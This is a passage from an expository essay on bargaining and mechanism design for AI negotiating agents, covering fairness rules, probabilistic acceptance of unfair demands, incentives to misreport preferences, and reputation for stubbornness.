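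Stastny and colleagues also proved a limit on how well policies from different equilibria can do against each other. Suppose the negotiator's policy belongs to an equilibrium that splits the 10 evenly, and the counterpart's belongs to one that gives the negotiator 4 and the counterpart 6. The counterpart can't get more than 5 from this negotiator, because otherwise a counterpart in the even-split equilibrium would gain by switching policies. By the same argument, the negotiator can't get more than 4. Together they get at most 9, so they lose at least 1 of the 10.

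A negotiator that reaches a full 4/6 deal with this counterpart has left its own equilibrium, and other counterparts can then also demand 6 from it. Keeping both policies unexploitable therefore requires some loss, even if the parties can talk beforehand or read each other's code.

Most equilibrium policies do much worse than the limit. Stastny and colleagues show that in repeated games the two sides can end up punishing each other forever, each treating the other as the one that broke the rules. In the concert game, the negotiator keeps choosing Bach, the counterpart keeps choosing Stravinsky, and both get 0 in every round. In the division of 10, demands of 5 and 6 also leave both sides with nothing, although each policy would have divided the whole surplus with a partner playing the same equilibrium. To recover part of that loss without encouraging more demands for 6, the negotiator has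 to accept them sometimes, but rarely enough that the counterpart doesn't gain by making them.

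## Refusing unfair demands often enough that they do not pay

A negotiator can sometimes accept less than its fair share without giving anyone a reason to offer it less. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a test for when this is safe. The negotiator should do worse than the fair outcome only if the counterpart does too. If bargaining fails, the negotiator should do worse than in the Nash equilibrium only if the counterpart does too.

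Yudkowsky's requirement is slightly stricter than our corrected definition of exploitation, which lets the negotiator fall below its benchmark as long as the counterpart gets no more than its own benchmark. Yudkowsky requires the counterpart to get strictly less. He assumed a "magical" definition of fairness rather than giving one, and asked how an agent that had it should deal with agents that disagree about what is fair.

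### Unfair deals that are safe to accept

Yudkowsky's example is the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, in which steady cooperation brings 12/12 and steady defection 8/8. Suppose a counterpart that can read the negotiator's program offers to cooperate in three of the four rounds if the negotiator cooperates in all four. The negotiator would get 9 and the counterpart 14, which is better for the negotiator than the 8 it would get from steady defection. But if the negotiator accepts such offers, every counterpart that can read its program will make them, so it should refuse.

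Suppose the counterpart sincerely believes that 11/13 is fair. The negotiator should refuse that too, because otherwise other agents would benefit from adopting equally convenient beliefs. But it can safely accept 10/11. The counterpart then gets 11, which is less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to 12/12, so it hasn't gained from its unusual idea of fairness. The deal is also safe by the counterpart's standards, since the negotiator gets 10, less than the 11 the counterpart considers fair. Both sides prefer it to 8/8.

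A negotiator can draw up a list of such deals in advance. Yudkowsky's list starts with the fair outcome, 100/100, and continues with 98/99 and 96/98. Each step is worse for both sides and more unfair to the negotiator. The list should perhaps stop well before the Nash equilibrium, which is the last resort. The counterpart draws up its own list, starting from what it considers fair, and the two look for a deal that both lists allow.

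We can apply this to the division of 10 if the parties are able to leave some of the money undivided. Suppose the negotiator considers 5/5 fair and the counterpart considers 4/6 fair. As in Yudkowsky's list, each accepts a loss only if the other loses at least half as much, compared with its own idea of a fair outcome. If u is the negotiator's share and v the counterpart's, the two conditions are

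v ≤ 5 − (5 − u)/2 and u ≤ 4 − (6 − v)/2.

The best deal that satisfies both parties gives one 3 units and the other 4. They waste 3 units, but they would have wasted all 10 if each had insisted on its fair share.

Yudkowsky warned that the negotiator has to count what the counterpart can get elsewhere. Suppose a factory would gain 5 by buying ten crates of parts at the fair price. The factory thinks this price is too high, so the seller agrees to a lower one but sells only five crates, which cuts the factory's gain to 4. But if the factory can buy another five crates next door on the same terms, it gains 8 in total, more than it would have gained by accepting the fair price.

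### Giving each side what the other considers fair

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler solution, in which each party gets the share that the *other* party considers fair for it. In our example, the counterpart thinks the negotiator should get 4, and the negotiator thinks the counterpart should get 5, so the result is 4/5, which wastes only 1 unit. The total of 9 is the most the two could get under the limit that Stastny and colleagues proved for policies from different equilibria.

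Under Armstrong's solution, a side's claim about what is fair affects the other side's share but not its own, so neither side has a reason to exaggerate. If the counterpart announces that a 1/9 split is fair, it still gets 5, but the negotiator gets 1 instead of 4. One commenter imagined "pirates", who care first about their own payoff and break ties by doing whatever is worst for the other side. A pirate would claim all 10 and leave the negotiator with nothing.

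Yudkowsky's list solves this problem because the counterpart's own payoff falls with each step down. Even a tiny drop is enough to stop a pirate, but stopping a spiteful counterpart takes a larger one. If it would give up 0.1 to make the negotiator lose 1, it has to lose more than 0.1 for each unit the negotiator loses.

The same commenter argued that agents with perfect knowledge of each other's decision procedures would shrink these losses towards zero and end up close to Armstrong's solution. Agents that know each other less well need a larger penalty, and they lose more surplus when they honestly disagree. Another commenter suggested giving the wasted unit to a third party, but either side might then try to bribe that party to return some of it.

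### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) developed Yudkowsky's idea into a procedure for any number of players. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains all the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, though it may be willing to exploit others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every player's fair set.

For this to work, the fair sets have to overlap. When the players divide 10, no outcome satisfies both "I get at least 5" and "I get at least 6". Garrabrant therefore requires that, whatever the others do, a player have some response that leaves it unexploited by its own standard. "I get at least 5" fails this requirement because no policy can guarantee a share of 5.

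Let r be an outcome, which lists every player's possibly random choice, and let rᵢ be player i's choice. Each player i must have a function fᵢ that assigns a nonempty, convex set of acceptable choices to each outcome. This function must have a closed graph, which is a form of continuity, and player i's fair set must consist of exactly those outcomes r for which rᵢ belongs to fᵢ(r). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one outcome in which every player's choice is acceptable to that player. To find a Pareto-optimal one, we can maximise the first player's utility over all such outcomes, then the second player's among those that remain, and so on.

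In Garrabrant's second example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probabilities p and q. Their utilities are

u₁ = 2q − p and u₂ = 2p − q,

so each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Each player thinks that the other should always cooperate while it cooperates only 90% of the time itself. This would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. Each refuses to let the other have more than 0.8 and also wants the other to lose 0.1 for every unit by which it falls short of 1.1 itself. Player 1 therefore accepts only outcomes in which

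u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u₁) = 0.69 + 0.1u₁.

Player 2's condition is the same with the two utilities swapped. At the best outcome that satisfies both, the players have the same utility u, where

u = 0.69 + 0.1u, which gives u = 0.69/0.9 ≈ 0.77.

Each player cooperates about 77% of the time and gets 0.77 instead of 1. If the players had only capped each other at 0.8, as in Armstrong's solution, each would have got 0.8. Giving each player a reason to accept the other's terms lowers each player's payoff by a further 0.03.

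In another of Garrabrant's examples, a very accommodating player considers any outcome in which it cooperates fair, and the other player objects only to getting less than its partner. Every outcome in which the accommodating player cooperates is then in both fair sets, and all of these outcomes are Pareto-optimal. The accommodating player's utility could be anything from 1 to −1, depending on how the procedure breaks ties, so the procedure can't protect a conflict-averse negotiator that considers every agreement fair.

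### Accepting an unfair demand with some probability

In many negotiations, the parties can't agree to waste a precise amount of value, because the negotiator can only accept or refuse the counterpart's demand. But the negotiator can get a similar result by choosing between the two at random. A comment on Yudkowsky's post suggested accepting the 11/13 deal with a probability of 80%. Since a refusal leaves each side with 8, the counterpart then gets 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 on average, the same as from the fair deal, while the negotiator gets 10.4.

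We can derive the general rule in the same way. Suppose the counterpart demands y, which is more than its benchmark payoff f, and gets d if talks break down. If the negotiator accepts with probability p, the counterpart's average payoff is py + (1 − p)d. The demand doesn't pay if this is less than f, which means that

p < (f − d)/(y − d).

In the division of 10, f is 5 and d is 0, so the negotiator has to accept with a probability below 5/y. The table gives the payoffs at exactly this limit:

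| Counterpart's demand | Limit on acceptance | Negotiator's average | Counterpart's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6, or 83.3% | 3.33 | 5 | 8.33 |
| 7 | 5/7, or 71.4% | 2.14 | 5 | 7.14 |
| 9 | 5/9, or 55.6% | 0.56 | 5 | 5.56 |
| 10 | 1/2, or 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A policy of accepting only 5 or more would leave both sides with 0 in every row. A counterpart that plays its best response asks for 5 under either policy, so the probabilistic rule does no worse against it. The probabilistic rule does better against a counterpart that asks for too much because it is stubborn, mistaken or sincerely committed to a different idea of fairness.

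If the negotiator accepts an offer of $4 with a probability of exactly 5/6, the counterpart is indifferent between demanding $5 and demanding $6, a weakness Armstrong's solution shares. Yudkowsky's version of the rule, described in the reference article *Ultimatum Game*, therefore stays slightly below that limit. It accepts the $4 offer 83% of the time, which gives the counterpart $4.98 on average and the negotiator $3.32. The counterpart's average payoff should keep falling as its demands rise.

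A margin of two cents is enough only if the counterpart knows the rule precisely. If it believes the negotiator accepts 85% of the time, it expects to get 5.1 by demanding 6. To allow for such errors, a designer could lower the acceptance probability to 75%, which would reduce the counterpart's average to 4.5 and the negotiator's to 3.

Lowering the probability of acceptance much further loses deals unnecessarily. One reader of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, so 40% for an offer of 4 out of 10. A fair offer is still the counterpart's best choice, since demanding 5 earns it 2.5 on average and demanding 6 earns it 2.4. But the negotiator then refuses even fair offers half the time. Samin replied that Yudkowsky's rule accepts as often as any policy can without becoming exploitable.

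A negotiator can use the same rule when making offers. If the counterpart refuses anything less than 6, the negotiator can offer 6 with a probability just below 5/6 and otherwise offer less, knowing that the counterpart will refuse. If the counterpart insists on 9, the negotiator should offer 9 at most 55% of the time.

#### Chicken

Samin applies the rule to other games as well, including a version of Chicken with these payoffs:

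| | Counterpart swerves | Counterpart goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiator swerves** | 0/0 | −1/5 |
| **Negotiator goes straight** | 5/−1 | −100/−100 |

The fair outcome in this example is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. (Some theorists define the fair outcome so that threats can't influence it.) If the counterpart instead commits to going straight, it gets 5 if the negotiator swerves and −100 if they crash. The negotiator should therefore swerve with a probability below

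(2 + 100)/(5 + 100) = 102/105 ≈ 97.1%.

The negotiator gives in almost every time, yet the counterpart would have done better by agreeing to the coin toss.

#### Making the probability credible

A single acceptance or refusal doesn't prove which probability the negotiator used. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a blog post, an employee of a financial technology company describes trying a similar approach before an annual review. The employee told their boss they would stay with 100% probability if they got the highest rating, 90% with an average one, 70% with a below-average one and 50% if they were put on a performance improvement plan. The employee got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

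The boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to fix the random draw in advance so that the boss could check it later, but the boss didn't think this was necessary. Such a check would be worthwhile with a conflict-averse agent, because the agent has a reason to roll again whenever the result requires it to refuse. A reader also warned that colleagues at a company less used to thinking about risk might see the scheme as a nasty trick.

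### How often the negotiator has to refuse

The rule requires the negotiator to refuse a demand with a probability above

1 − (f − d)/(y − d) = (y − f)/(y − d).

The numerator is what the counterpart would gain over its benchmark, and the denominator is what it loses if the negotiator refuses instead of accepting. The ratio is above 0 whenever the demand is unfair, so **an agent that always reaches agreement, whatever the counterpart demands, can't have a best-response gain of 0** with a fair benchmark. Refusing occasionally may not help much. If an agent refuses any demand at most 10% of the time, a counterpart can demand all 10 and get at least 9 on average, for a best-response gain of at least 4.

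An agent that follows this rule may still reach agreement in every negotiation, because counterparts that know the rule will make fair demands. A very exploitable agent can have the same perfect record, so an evaluator needs to look at how an agent responds to unfair demands.

**Rare refusals deter unfair demands only if a breakdown hurts the counterpart badly.** In Chicken, the counterpart risks losing 105 to gain 3, so the negotiator has to refuse just over 3/105 of the time, or about 2.9%. When the counterpart demands 6 out of 10 instead of the fair 5, it risks 6 to gain 1, so the negotiator has to refuse more than 1/6 of the time. If the counterpart has an alternative deal worth 4, the surplus is only 6, and splitting it evenly gives the negotiator 3 and the counterpart 7. A demand for 8 is again 1 more than fair, but the counterpart now risks only 4, so the negotiator has to refuse more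 than 1/4 of the time.

The formula doesn't include the negotiator's own losses from breakdown, so an agent that values breakdown at −4 has to refuse as often as one that values it at 0, even though each refusal hurts it more. The rule is still much easier on such an agent than "accept only 5 or more", since the agent refuses an offer of 4 only about one time in six. But the principal has to bind the agent to the rule in either case.

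The negotiator needs to know how much breakdown would hurt the counterpart. Suppose the negotiator swerves 97.1% of the time because it thinks the counterpart would lose 100 in a crash, when it would actually lose only 20. Going straight then earns the counterpart about 4.3 on average, more than twice its fair payoff. To be safe, the negotiator should assume that breakdown would hurt the counterpart as little as it plausibly could. Samin recommends never giving in if the negotiator knows nothing about the counterpart's payoffs. The counterpart may also lie about its payoffs, which is a separate problem.

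#### Other negotiators that give in

The formula assumes that the counterpart knows which policy it faces. If it can't tell negotiators apart, it will respond to their average behaviour. *Ultimatum Game* describes a negotiator that accepts offers of $3 70% of the time, so a proposer who offers $3 gets $4.90 on average. Some other negotiators are "doves", who accept $3 90% of the time, which raises the proposer's average to $6.30. If more than one negotiator in 14 is a dove, offering $3 to everyone earns more than $5 on average.

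If some negotiators are conflict-averse "doves", the others have to refuse unfair demands more often to make up for them. When a quarter are doves, the rest have to accept a $3 offer less than about 65% of the time. Doves therefore make negotiation harder for anyone a counterpart might mistake for one.

Such a mixture seems realistic for today's agents. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that language models behaved in several ways when playing the ultimatum game. Sometimes the models accepted minimal amounts, like the selfish players of textbook game theory, and at other times they rejected low offers, as people often do.

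People seem to be stricter than Yudkowsky's rule requires. *Ultimatum Game* estimates from experiments that proposers lose about $0.80 on average for each dollar they cut from their offer. Such strictness may make sense in a population that includes doves. People are also far more likely to accept $2 when they know the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more. This suggests they refuse partly to discourage unfair offers, since refusing can't do that when the proposer had no choice.

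### When the counterpart can make another offer

The rule can fail if the counterpart can make a better offer after a refusal. Suppose it first demands 9, which the negotiator accepts about half the time, and offers a 5/5 split if the negotiator refuses. A commenter on Samin's post pointed out that the counterpart would get 7 on average and the negotiator 3.

The formula gives the right answer if we use the correct value of d. If a refusal leads to a fair deal, the counterpart then gets 5 instead of 0, so d = 5. The limit on the acceptance probability becomes (5 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0, so the negotiator should always refuse the first demand.

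Samin suggests two ways to handle this. The negotiator can refuse the first offer, explain its policy, and randomise only when the counterpart can't make any more offers. Or it can keep making counteroffers until the counterpart stops improving its terms, and apply the rule to the final offer.

Neither works well if circumstances change. A counterpart may return with a better offer because its alternative turned out worse than expected, or because it learned something about the goods. A negotiator that refuses to reopen talks misses some good deals, but one that always reopens them lets a counterpart make an extreme demand and later pretend to have learned something. The commenter who raised this problem didn't see a strategy that avoids both risks, and Samin's suggestions don't provide one.

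### What the rule costs against a counterpart that never yields

A counterpart may go straight in Chicken whatever the negotiator does. A negotiator that always swerves gets −1 against it. A negotiator that follows the rule crashes 3/105 of the time, so its average is

(102/105) × (−1) + (3/105) × (−100) ≈ −3.83.

The rule therefore costs it 2.83 in each such encounter. In return, counterparts that respond to incentives treat it fairly.

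Suppose a fraction q of counterparts never yield. All the others agree to the coin toss when they face the rule, but go straight against a negotiator that always swerves. The rule then earns 2(1 − q) − 3.83q on average, while always swerving earns −1. The rule is better if

q < 3/5.83 ≈ 51%.

A negotiator that never swerves when the counterpart commits to going straight also gets 2 from the responsive counterparts, but −100 from the unyielding ones. This beats always swerving only if fewer than 2.9% of counterparts are unyielding. Swerving most of the time and refusing occasionally beats always swerving in a much wider range of conditions.

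Whether the rule is worthwhile depends heavily on how much the negotiator loses in a crash. If it loses 1000 instead of 100, the rule still requires a 2.9% chance of refusing, because the counterpart's payoffs haven't changed. But the negotiator's average payoff against an unyielding counterpart falls to about −29.5, so the rule is worthwhile only if fewer than about 9.5% of counterparts are unyielding.

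This can make a principal and its agent disagree. If the principal loses 100 in a crash but the agent dislikes a crash as much as losing 1000, then at any level between 9.5% and 51% the principal wants the agent to follow the rule, while the agent would prefer to swerve every time.

Suppose the stakes are lower and the parties divide 10. Some counterparts always demand 6, and the rest demand 6 only if they know that the negotiator will accept it. A negotiator that follows the rule earns an average of 3.33 from the first group and 5 from the second, while one that always accepts earns 4 from everyone. The rule is therefore better as long as fewer than 60% of counterparts always demand 6. A negotiator that accepts only 5 or more gets nothing from those counterparts, so they must make up less than 20% for it to do better than one that always accepts.

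### Counterparts that commit before they know the rule

If a counterpart knows that a negotiator follows this rule, it has no financial reason to make an unfair demand. DiGiovanni objects that the counterpart may have to commit before it knows this. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, agents make commitments at different times while still uncertain about each other's commitments. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that their beliefs are accurate or that their policies form an equilibrium.

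Suppose a counterpart believes that 90% of negotiators accept any demand for 6 and that the rest follow the rule. It expects to get about 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9 by locking in a demand for 6, so the commitment is reasonable given its beliefs. If it then meets a negotiator that follows the rule, both sides do worse than they would have with a fair deal. This will happen often if the 90% estimate was much too high.

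A commenter on Samin's post adds that the two sides are in symmetrical positions. A negotiator commits to the rule hoping that counterparts will adapt to it, just as a counterpart commits to a high demand hoping that negotiators will adapt to that. The argument that the negotiator should stand firm seems to apply equally to the counterpart.

Samin answers that a negotiator should respond to the demand the same way regardless of when or how the counterpart came to make it. The counterpart then gains nothing by committing early, because a negotiator that follows the rule still holds the counterpart to less than 5 on average. If negotiators made an exception for counterparts that hadn't known about the rule, counterparts would benefit from staying ignorant. Samin adds that it shouldn't matter whether the counterpart was trying to predict this particular negotiator or negotiators in general.

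This rule doesn't apply to obstacles that nobody created to influence the negotiator. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder in the road, because refusing to swerve won't discourage boulders. *Ultimatum Game* similarly advises against rejecting a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. Counterparts might try to exploit this exception by acting through something that can't negotiate, such as a simple program or an employee with no authority to change the terms. The negotiator should apply the rule to whoever sent the program or the employee.

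Samin's answer shows that the rule doesn't reward early commitments, but it doesn't refute DiGiovanni's objection that some counterparts will make them anyway. How much this matters depends on how many such counterparts there are and how bad breakdown is. When the parties divide 10, a negotiator who meets a counterpart committed to 6 gets about 0.67 less than by giving in. In Chicken, the difference is 2.83, or about 28.5 if the negotiator loses 1000 in a crash.

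If negotiators follow the rule consistently, fewer counterparts should commit to unfair demands over time, because such demands earn less than fair ones. This requires counterparts to observe the results and change their policies, which may not be possible in a single dispute between two powerful AI systems. A principal can also publish the rule before negotiations begin, but this won't deter a counterpart that refuses to read it. DiGiovanni notes that an agent may deliberately avoid learning about the other side's commitments to show that those commitments can't influence it.

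## Removing the counterpart's incentive to misreport its preferences

The acceptance limit in the previous section depends on how much the counterpart would lose if negotiations broke down, which often only the counterpart knows. For example, a buyer with no other supplier can claim to have three. An agent that believes such claims gives money away, while one that ignores everything the counterpart tells it misses deals that would suit both sides. Economists have therefore developed procedures under which the counterpart does best by telling the truth, but these usually prevent some deals that would have benefited both parties.

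### Honesty that always pays and honesty that pays on average

Suppose a procedure asks each party for its preferences and then picks an outcome by a published rule. Let θ be the counterpart's true preferences, θ′ any others it might report, and r the negotiator's report. The counterpart never gains by lying if

u_C(outcome(θ, r); θ) ≥ u_C(outcome(θ′, r); θ) for every θ, θ′ and r.

A procedure is *strategy-proof* if honest reporting is the best choice for each party, even when that party knows exactly what the other will report.

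A weaker standard, *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, requires only that honesty be each party's best strategy on average, given its beliefs about the other party and assuming the other is honest. A counterpart that has more information than those beliefs reflect may still gain by lying.

Results about these definitions also apply to ordinary haggling, even though the definitions seem to cover only procedures that ask the parties for their preferences. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain why in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, we can build a procedure that asks both parties for their preferences, works out how each would have haggled in that equilibrium, and imposes the result. If a party could gain by lying to this procedure, it could also have gained by haggling differently in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium.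 This is known as the revelation principle.

### Lying to an agent that applies Nash's solution

A designer who wants fairness might have the agent ask for the counterpart's preferences and then propose the Nash solution, the deal with the largest product of both sides' gains over breakdown. In the division of 10, a counterpart with no alternative gets 5. If it claims to have an alternative worth 4, it gets 7, and if it claims one worth 8, it gets 9. It can also gain by hiding its dislike of breakdown. If both sides treat breakdown as a loss of 4, the Nash solution splits the money evenly, but a counterpart that conceals this dislike gets 7.

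A party can similarly gain by lying about its attitude to risk. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a risk-averse country that is joining the European Union and negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1, which it wants to be high. Under Nash's solution, the country gets a tariff of 1/3 if it is honest and 1/2 if it claims to be indifferent to risk. Crawford and Varian proved in 1979 that each party does best to appear as tolerant of risk as it credibly can, whatever the other reports. When the parties are dividing a single good and both do this, each gets half.

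In that case the two sides' lies cancel out, and a party loses if it reports its fears honestly while the other does not. A conflict-averse agent can avoid that loss without lying by reporting its principal's preferences instead of its own. Claims about outside alternatives are harder to deal with, because the two sides' exaggerations have no natural limit at which they meet. For example, if each side claims an alternative worth 6, no division of 10 satisfies both.

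With more than one good, lying can also reduce the total value of the deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses a test problem with 100 units each of two goods, A and B. A unit of A is worth 2 to the negotiator and 1 to the counterpart, and the reverse is true of B. If both are honest, Nash's solution gives the negotiator all of A and the counterpart all of B, which is worth 200 to each. Suppose the counterpart claims that it, too, values A almost twice as much as B. Nash's solution then gives it all of B plus about 25 units of A, to compensate it for getting the good it claims to value less. The counterpart's true payoff rises to 225, the negotiator's falls to 150, and the total falls from 400 to 375.

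The negotiator can protect itself by lying too. If it claims to value both goods equally, Nash's solution must give it at least 100 units in total. The counterpart can then get at most 100 units, and would like them all to be B. If the counterpart also claims to value the goods equally, and the parties settle the resulting tie sensibly, they still reach the efficient deal. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) proves a general version of this. Under Nash's solution and several others, one equilibrium of the game in which both parties misreport their preferences gives them what they would have bought in a competitive market with equal budgets.

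However, the misreporting game can have other equilibria. Kıbrıs (2002) warns in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that outcomes after manipulation may not even be Pareto-optimal. A designer who relies on both sides' lies producing a good outcome is taking a considerable risk.

### Why honest bargaining has to lose some deals

Suppose a seller has one object to sell. It is worth c to the seller and v to the buyer, so a sale creates a surplus of v − c if v is higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite make the following assumptions:

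- Each party knows its own valuation, and the two valuations are independent of each other.
- Each valuation can fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both parties value money at face value and are indifferent to risk.
- Nobody outside the negotiation adds money to it.
- Each party, knowing its own valuation, expects to do at least as well as with no deal.

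They proved that under these conditions, no Bayesian incentive compatible procedure can produce a sale every time v is higher than c. No strategy-proof procedure can either, because strategy-proofness is the stricter requirement.

The proof adds up the gains that both parties must receive to report honestly. A buyer could understate its value by a small amount e. It would then pay what a buyer with that lower value pays, but gain e more than that buyer whenever it got the object. To keep it honest, the procedure must leave it better off than the lower-value buyer by at least e times the lower-value buyer's probability of getting the object. Adding up these differences from the lowest possible value gives the minimum gain for a buyer with each value.

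If v and c are both equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and every worthwhile sale goes ahead, then a buyer with value t buys with probability t. A buyer with value v must therefore gain at least

∫₀ᵛ t dt = v²/2,

which is 1/6 on average. By the same argument, the seller must also gain at least 1/6 on average. Keeping both honest thus takes 1/3, but the sales create only 1/6, since v exceeds c half the time, and then by 1/3 on average. An outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6 to every negotiation.

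The assumption about ranges matters, as an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite shows. The object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, and neither side has a reason to lie. Private information is much less of an obstacle to worthwhile sales when everyone knows a price that suits every pair who should trade.

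### What three procedures cost

The best that two parties can do in the uniform case is a *double auction*, which Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied earlier. Both parties name a price at the same time. If the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A gap of x between v and c has density 1 − x, so the average surplus is

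∫ x(1 − x) dx from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

This is 84% of the maximum possible, 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any other bargaining game does better if both parties are free to stay out.

By the revelation principle, there is an equivalent procedure in which both parties report their valuations and trade at a price of (v + c + 0.5)/3 if the buyer's reported value v exceeds the seller's reported cost c by at least 1/4. Honesty is then best on average but not in every case. If the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's cost is 0.3, an honest buyer pays 0.57, but a buyer who has found out the seller's cost can report 0.55 and pay 0.45. The weaker standard offers little protection against a counterpart that has studied the agent or read its code.

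A strategy-proof procedure would protect the agent even then, but few exist. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that they are essentially all *posted prices*, where somebody fixes a price in advance and the parties trade if both accept it. Roughly, this is because the price can't depend on either party's report. If reporting a lower value reduced the price, the buyer would understate its value, and the same argument applies to the seller's report.

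Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, state the conditions. The procedure must never leave a party worse off than having no deal, and the seller must receive exactly what the buyer pays. They show that a procedure allowed to keep some of the buyer's payment can produce larger gains from trade than any posted price. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, obtained a similar result for parties bargaining over several goods at once, so adding goods to the negotiation doesn't help much.

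At a posted price of 1/2, the parties trade when v is at least 1/2 and c is at most 1/2. They trade a quarter of the time, with an average surplus of 1/2 per trade, so the average surplus per negotiation is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum. This share can be lower for other distributions, but McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can still achieve at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

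A designer who builds only the seller's agent doesn't need a procedure that keeps both sides honest. The agent can name a price based on its own cost, and the buyer can only accept or refuse, so the buyer has nothing to gain by lying about its value. The most profitable price is (1 + c)/2:

| Procedure | The parties trade when | Average surplus | Share of maximum | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
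| Every worthwhile sale (needs a subsidy) | v > c | 0.167 | 100% | – |
| Double auction | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 0.141 | 84% | 0.070 |
| Posted price of 1/2 | v ≥ 1/2 ≥ c | 0.125 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Seller's agent names the price | v ≥ (1 + c)/2 | 0.125 | 75% | 0.083 |

Letting the seller name the price loses as much total surplus as posting a price of 1/2, but the seller's principal gains more than under any other procedure in the table. This principal therefore gives up nothing by removing the buyer's incentive to lie, and the loss falls on the buyer.

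### Whether a conflict-averse agent can let those deals go

Each of these procedures works only if the parties walk away when the rules require it. At a posted price of 1/2, they walk away from half of all worthwhile sales. Suppose the object is worth 0.2 to the seller and 0.45 to the buyer. The buyer refuses to pay 0.5, although both would gain from a sale at 0.33. A conflict-averse seller's agent will be tempted to suggest 0.33. But if buyers expect this, even one who values the object at 0.9 will refuse 0.5 at first, because honesty is no longer the buyer's best strategy.

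If the principal can bind the agent to a single offer, the agent's aversion to failed sales does little harm. For example, an agent that has a cost of 0.3 and dislikes a failed sale as much as losing 0.2 asks for 0.55 instead of 0.65. Its principal's average gain falls from 0.1225 to 0.1125, while the average surplus rises from 0.18 to 0.21 because more buyers accept.

Suppose instead that the price is posted at 1/2 and the agents on both sides treat a failed deal as a loss of 1/6. The buyer's agent then accepts if v is at least 1/3, and the seller's agent accepts if c is at most 2/3. The average surplus is 4/27, or 89% of the maximum, which is more than the double auction achieves. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because some principals now lose money. For example, a seller's agent may accept 0.5 for an object the seller values at 0.6.

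Both principals still gain on average, but each would prefer that only the other's agent were averse to failed deals. If only the seller's agent is averse, the seller's average gain falls from 0.063 to 0.056 and the buyer's rises from 0.063 to 0.083. If both agents are more strongly averse and treat a failed deal as a loss of 1/2, they trade every time and the average surplus is zero. The principal can prevent deals made at a loss by setting a price floor at cost, which also brings back the missed sales.

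In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia found that two parties can trade efficiently despite private information if they are sufficiently risk-averse. The result concerns parties trading for themselves, so it doesn't necessarily favour using cautious agents. If only the agents are risk-averse, a deal that is efficient by their preferences may not be efficient by their principals'.

### Pretending to be stubborn

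A counterpart can also mislead the negotiator by acting as if it would never accept less than 6. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled this pretence in 2000. Each party in their model has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it makes one demand and never changes it, and any other party can imitate a stubborn one. Each side waits for the other to give in, and the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be genuinely stubborn.

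Suppose that both parties demand 6 out of 10, each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, and 1 party in 100 is stubborn. A party gets 4 if it gives in and 6 if it wins, and it loses about 0.4 by waiting another day to give in. It is therefore willing to wait for the extra 2 only if the other gives in at a rate of at least 0.4/2 = 0.2 per day. In equilibrium both give in at this rate, so the average delay is about two and a half days. Neither party expects more than the 4 it would get by giving in at once, so together they lose 2 of the 10 by pretending to be stubborn.

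A party with a more modest demand builds a reputation for stubbornness faster. If the negotiator holds out for 5 against the counterpart's 6, the same reasoning has the negotiator giving in at a rate of 0.5 per day and the counterpart at 0.4, so each day the negotiator holds out is stronger evidence that it is stubborn. In equilibrium, the counterpart makes up for building its reputation more slowly by giving in immediately 60% of the time. It averages 5, the same as if it had accepted an even split, while the negotiator averages 4.6. Abreu and Gul also showed that if genuine stubbornness is very rare and the parties can imitate many kinds of stubborn people, the delay disappears and two equally patient parties get about 5 each.

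Aversion to conflict reverses this. Suppose the negotiator also experiences each day of dispute as a loss of 0.4. Waiting is now worthwhile for the negotiator only if the counterpart gives in at a rate of 0.8 per day, so any counterpart that holds out soon looks stubborn. In equilibrium, the negotiator gives in immediately 82% of the time, and the counterpart averages 5.8.

If the counterpart can read the negotiator's code and sees that the negotiator is free to give in, the negotiator cannot build a reputation for stubbornness and gives in at once. If the code instead binds the negotiator to 5, any counterpart that is only pretending to be stubborn gives in at once, but negotiations with a genuinely stubborn counterpart still break down.

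### Language models with private information

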